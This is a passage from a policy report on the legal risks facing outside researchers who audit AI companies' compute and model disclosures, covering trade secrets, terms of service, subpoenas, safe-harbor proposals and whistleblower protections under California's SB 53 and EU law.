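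xAI appealed. At a hearing on November 18, the appeals court judges appeared skeptical of its position and cited earlier decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports greater transparency in the case. Its brief, summarized in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems.

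A law requiring compute totals could face a similar challenge, and the March ruling suggests that a company would have to explain how a particular figure was a trade secret. That claim is plausible for a model's training compute, which can indicate how efficient the developer is, but less plausible for figures a company has already disclosed, such as OpenAI's total capacity. Bekavac and Palmieri make a comparable point about X, which treated data as too confidential for researchers while selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month.

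Anthropic gave a different reason for redacting METR's report: the details could help other developers go faster. Of the six disclosures, this concern applies mainly to research compute and internal use. Snapshot identifiers and dates of public model changes reveal much less about how to build a better model.

Detailed site data raises security concerns because an attacker could use plans of a data center's power lines, backup generators and network connections. None of the six disclosures requires such plans. Epoch AI already publishes the locations and estimated power of many of the largest sites, so annual electricity figures for those sites would give an attacker little extra help.

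### Ranges, delays and redaction logs

Companies could protect much of the sensitive information without withholding it entirely. They could publish a range for training compute, such as 1 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders would lose little, since their own estimates are much less precise. But the ranges should start and end at legal thresholds, because a range of 0.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not show whether the American laws covered the model.

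Ranges are less suitable for the shares of chip-hours, so an auditor would need the exact figures. If the company in the earlier example reported that training and research took between 25% and 35% of its chip-hours, the range would span 216 million chip-hours, more than the 148 million that were missing.

Delaying publication would keep the figures exact but make them less useful to competitors, because AI companies are expanding so quickly. Researchers could still compare the figures with satellite images and accounts from the original date. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach for information about how internal and public models are related, with regulators and auditors receiving it first and the public a little later. Officials would also need compute figures immediately, because otherwise a model could be in use for months before they learned it had crossed a threshold.

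Companies could also report combined figures, such as electricity use for a whole region instead of each site. This would protect individual sites, but researchers could no longer compare a site's electricity use with its cooling equipment, so combined figures are a poor substitute where the site is already public.

When a company removes information from a disclosure, it should publish a redaction log that lists each removal, the general type of information, the reason, and whether any conclusion depends on it. California's redaction rules and METR's report on Anthropic already cover some of this. Readers who can't see a compute figure would then at least know that it exists and could ask an auditor or regulator to check it.

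## Legal risks and protections for outside researchers

Even if companies published more data, outside researchers would still have to do some of their checking without permission. American law generally allows their methods, but each one gives a company or somebody else possible grounds to object:

| Method | Main legal risk | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending test prompts to an API | The provider's terms of service; computer-misuse law if the tester gets around a block | Using an ordinary paid account |
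| Scraping (copying web pages automatically) | The site's terms; copyright, if the researcher republishes the pages | Collecting only facts, from pages that need no login |
| Satellite and aerial images | The image seller's license; flight rules | Publishing measurements instead of images; hiring a licensed pilot |
| Publishing an accusation | Defamation suits; subpoenas | Giving the estimate, its error range and the company's reply |
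| Using leaked figures | Trade-secret law | Playing no part in the leak |

### Testing, scraping and photography

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, forbids access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money had not broken the act, because he had permission to use the database. A customer who sends test prompts through an ordinary paid account is probably safe for a similar reason. A researcher who opens accounts under false names after the company closes their original account is in a weaker position.

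For researchers who collect data from company websites, contract claims are a more practical risk than claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that hiQ probably didn't violate the Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Copyright is less of a concern for this research because it doesn't protect facts, such as a model's name, price or release date.

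Anyone may reuse images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. Licenses for sharper commercial images may restrict republication, so a team might be able to publish its count of cooling units but not the image that would let others check it. In the United States, drone pilots need a federal certificate for non-recreational flights, and some states restrict photographs of private property.

Taking a photograph can lead to a trade secret claim even when the photographer is in legal airspace. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court treated aerial photography of a half-built chemical plant as an improper way to discover a trade secret. Gas turbines in plain view outside a finished data center are much less likely to count as a secret, but photographs of an unfinished building's interior could raise a similar problem.

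### Terms of service that restrict testing

Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Only Cohere's terms mention it directly, prohibiting use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against developing competing products. A professor who publishes test results isn't developing a competing product, though one who trains a small model on the service's answers comes closer to doing so.

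The other three developers are Meta, DeepSeek and AI21. Meta and AI21 had the lowest overall scores for disclosing changes to their models, while Cohere had the highest percentage score. A company can therefore publish a lot about its models and still forbid outsiders to check what it publishes. Together AI, the only host in the study that disclosed its quantization settings, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

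Anthropic enforced its terms in the summer of 2025 by cutting off OpenAI's API access. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy*.

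Abraham and Bucknall cite this case as evidence that companies can use competing-product clauses against benchmarking. But Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. The company didn't make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The OpenAI case may not predict how a company would treat an academic. OpenAI was about to release a direct competitor to Claude, whereas a university team has no product to sell, and cutting it off could make the company look as if it were hiding something. But an academic also has less bargaining power than OpenAI, and a company may be able to cut off access without alleging any misuse. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited compute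 and said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI.

A company can end a study by closing the researcher's account, without going to court. If the study depends on checking a model every hour for months, the researcher can't recover the missed readings.

### Measuring the ads that Facebook missed

The closest precedent for this kind of research comes from political advertising. Facebook requires advertisers to declare ads about elections, politics or social issues, and keeps those ads in a public archive for seven years. Other ads disappear from its Ad Library when they stop running. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out that a political ad therefore disappears too if the advertiser doesn't declare it and Facebook doesn't detect it.

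Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, measured how often this happened. They started with pages that had run at least one known political ad. From July 9, 2020 to February 9, 2021, they used software to try to copy each page's active ads from the Ad Library's website daily, including ads that nobody had labeled political. Fourteen days after first finding an ad, the software checked whether Facebook had since labeled it. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

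To find the missed ads, the team identified advertisers that were clearly political. Facebook's rules require such advertisers to declare all their ads, so the team didn't have to judge each one. These advertisers ran 116,963 ads that they didn't declare and that Facebook didn't detect within 14 days. In the same length of time, Facebook detected 72,678 undeclared ads across all the pages, so it missed 61% more ads than it detected.

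Many of Facebook's detections were also wrong. Three of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 ads from American advertisers that Facebook had detected as political. They judged that 166 (55%) weren't political and couldn't agree on another 69. If the same error rate applied worldwide, Facebook would have correctly detected about 32,500 ads, even counting the disputed ones as correct, and missed 3.6 political ads for each one it caught.

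The count of missed ads is a minimum. The team didn't track pages that had never run a known political ad, and its data lacked about a quarter of the political ads available through Facebook's API, partly because the website loaded at most 7,800 of a page's ads at a time.

The audit was possible because Facebook listed all active ads, including those it hadn't classified as political, and had a written rule that outsiders could apply. The American compute threshold is also a written rule, but there is no public list of training runs to check against it.

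### Why Facebook closed the researchers' accounts

Le Pochat and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook's terms may prohibit the automated copying they did, but argue that the public interest justified it. Facebook took action against two of them, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University, over a different project, Ad Observatory. That project relied on a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the political ads Facebook showed them.

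Facebook said in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021) that it acted because the extension evaded its detection systems and collected information about users who had not installed it or agreed to take part. The company had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, and sent a formal demand to stop in October. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts and the project's access to the platform.

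The researchers' lawyers describe the events differently in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* (2021). They say the extension collected limited, anonymous information from consenting users, and that Facebook acted hours after Edelson told it the team was studying disinformation about the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. In an interview with Angwin, a journalist at The Markup, Edelson said she doubted that privacy was Facebook's real reason.

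Facebook had also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to justify its decision. Levine (2021), writing for the agency's consumer protection bureau in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, told Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that the company had since corrected its claim. The letter did not require Facebook to restore the accounts, and Levine wrote that resolving such disputes was not the agency's role.

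Facebook had offered the team its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 elections, which it described as more comprehensive than what the extension collected, but the researchers declined. Even with that data, they would have needed an independent record to tell whether it left anything out.

AI researchers can avoid part of this dispute by testing models with prompts that they wrote themselves and that contain no information about other users. A company would then have a harder time citing privacy as its reason for closing a researcher's account.

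### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

Publishing a critical report carries other risks. In 2023, X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech there. X alleged that the group had scraped posts in breach of its terms and gained improper access to data held by another company. It sought compensation for lost advertising but did not sue for defamation.

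A federal judge dismissed X's case against the group in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X's losses came from advertisers' reactions to the group's reports, not from the scraping. An AI company that tried to recover lost sales from a researcher who had breached its terms might face the same objection. But X appealed, and the first ruling alone took almost eight months, during which a small group would have had to pay for lawyers.

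To win a defamation case in the United States, a company has to prove that the researcher published a false statement of fact. A prominent company would probably also have to prove that the researcher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The statement "Our estimate is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, within a factor of three, and the company reports 0.8 × 10^26" is therefore much easier to defend than "the company lied about its compute".

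Critics can also receive subpoenas in a lawsuit against somebody else. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in the company's litigation with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and intimidating.

One recipient was the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee when a man brought the documents to his home on August 19, 2025, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Johnston has said the subpoena asked about every former employee the group had spoken to and what the group had told them. Such a demand could discourage insiders from talking to a researcher, even if the researcher never has to comply.

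OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied trying to intimidate the groups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that Encode, another recipient, had sided with Musk early in the case, and that having a sheriff deliver the subpoenas was standard procedure. Johnston replied that the Midas Project had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked.

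OpenAI won the trial against Musk in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). The win doesn't settle whether OpenAI needed such broad information from the nonprofits. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston says insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena.

### Using leaked figures

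Some of the most useful figures on computing capacity come from leaks, such as the OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Under US law, someone who receives a trade secret can be liable if they know, or should know, that the source obtained or disclosed it improperly.

xAI tested how far this liability extends when it sued OpenAI for hiring eight of its employees. Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, reports that the alleged secrets concerned xAI's data centers and its chatbot, Grok. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI. She dismissed a revised version in June, holding that asking new employees about their past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit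 Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

A researcher who asks a former employee general questions could make a similar argument. Asking for a copy of the company's chip logs would be much riskier. The former employee is also at greater risk than the researcher, because former employees have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

### Comparing the proposed safe harbors

A safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from some of these consequences. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbor for public-interest research and journalism to its terms, and more than 200 researchers supported the idea the next year. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed that regulators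 create a safe harbor for benchmarking.

| | Knight First Amendment Institute | Longpre and colleagues | Abraham and Bucknall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would grant it | Facebook | AI companies | Regulators |
| Work it would protect | Public-interest research and journalism on the platform | Safety testing, including attempts to make a model misbehave | Benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research |
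| Main conditions | Protecting users' privacy | Good faith and responsible disclosure of flaws | Possibly open methods, noncommercial purpose and notice to the provider |
| Protection against losing an account | Yes, for research within the exception | Yes, as a separate promise | Not specified |

Abraham and Bucknall's proposal best fits the tests in this field, because checking whether a provider has swapped or compressed a model is a form of benchmarking. It would also bind companies that didn't volunteer. But it should explicitly protect researchers' accounts, since losing access is the most likely penalty.

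Two possible conditions on legal protection for researchers need care. If researchers had to notify a provider before testing, a dishonest provider could send their prompts to the genuine model, so notice should come after they have collected the data. A strict rule against commercial purposes could also exclude newspapers and research firms such as SemiAnalysis, which sell what they publish.

Longpre and colleagues' proposal would help with API tests that a company accepts as safety research, but a company could argue that checking for a cheaper model doesn't qualify. Their 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also proposes standard reports for flaws in models and a central body to pass them on to affected companies. These would be little use for compute figures, because a missing figure isn't a flaw in a model.

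Companies' existing policies have a similar limitation. Many promise not to take legal action against people who find security holes and report them privately. A researcher who discovers that a provider has changed its model without saying so has not found a security hole, and usually wants to publish the result. Anthropic's statement that it would allow benchmarking is more relevant, but explicit permission in its terms would be more dependable than a comment to reporters.

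Only the Knight First Amendment Institute's proposal clearly covers scraping, and it concerns Facebook. None of the three proposals would change a satellite company's license or protect someone who leaks a trade secret. A promise not to sue over research wouldn't prevent a subpoena like the one the Midas Project received, because that subpoena came from a case in which the group wasn't the defendant.

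### What employees may report in California

Employees can know things that outsiders can't infer, such as how many chips a training run used. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues.

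Other employees have narrower rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations to the government or to people inside the company with authority to act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee can therefore report a violation of SB 53. Contractors generally can't rely on either protection, even though AI companies often hire them to test models.

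Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

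These protections do little to get information to outside researchers. Neither law explicitly protects an employee who gives a compute figure to an academic, a reporter or the public. The state's public-records law also exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, but only in anonymized and combined form.

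Critics say that lawmakers weakened SB 53 shortly before passing it. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature describes protections for both contractors and employees. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between September 2 and 5 had restricted the protections to employees in critical safety roles. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said the result balanced public safety with companies' trade secrets. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that even the final provisions have serious side effects and that California already had strong general protections.

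Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a company has violated SB 53 can report it, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates its criticism when it describes the law as offering no protection before harm occurs, except when someone predicts a catastrophe. The criticism is more accurate for dangers that break no law. Only covered employees can report those, and the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

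### Would the law protect a report of understated compute?

The answer in California depends on whether the wrong figure breaks a law. SB 53 doesn't require a public compute figure, so a false one isn't automatically a violation:

| What the company does | Does it violate SB 53? | Could an employee safely report it to the attorney general? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, states 3 × 10^25 and publishes no transparency report | Yes, because the report is missing | Yes |
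| Publishes the transparency report but states 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the truth is 5 × 10^26 | Probably not, unless the figure misleads people about catastrophic risk | Only with reasonable cause to believe the figure breaks this or another law |
| Promises in its safety framework to run new tests whenever compute rises fourfold, then understates the rise to avoid them | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes |
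| Leaves a data center out of a voluntary capacity total | Probably not | Probably not, unless the total also misled investors or customers illegally |

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the violation happened, but doesn't have to prove it. In the first example, an engineer who has seen the training log could easily meet that standard, while someone who knows only that the run seemed unusually large might not.

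An employee may also be unsure whether SB 53 applies to their company. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers above the compute threshold. Other companies may have crossed it without saying so. The law requires developers above the threshold to notify covered employees of their rights, so an employee who receives such a notice could infer that the company is above the threshold, even when outsiders can't determine this from public documents.

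Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include a materially false capacity figure in a financial filing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also shields employees and contractors who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't shield someone who discloses the same secret to a researcher.

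European law fits the problem better because developers must document their training compute for regulators. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act, including false figures in that documentation. It also covers contractors and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, whistleblowers' family members. It can protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when authorities fail to act on a report. However, an engineer employed in California may not be able to rely on it.

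The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related legal violations or serious dangers. It would not require companies to publish compute figures, so an employee who reported an understated total would usually still have to connect it to such a violation or danger.
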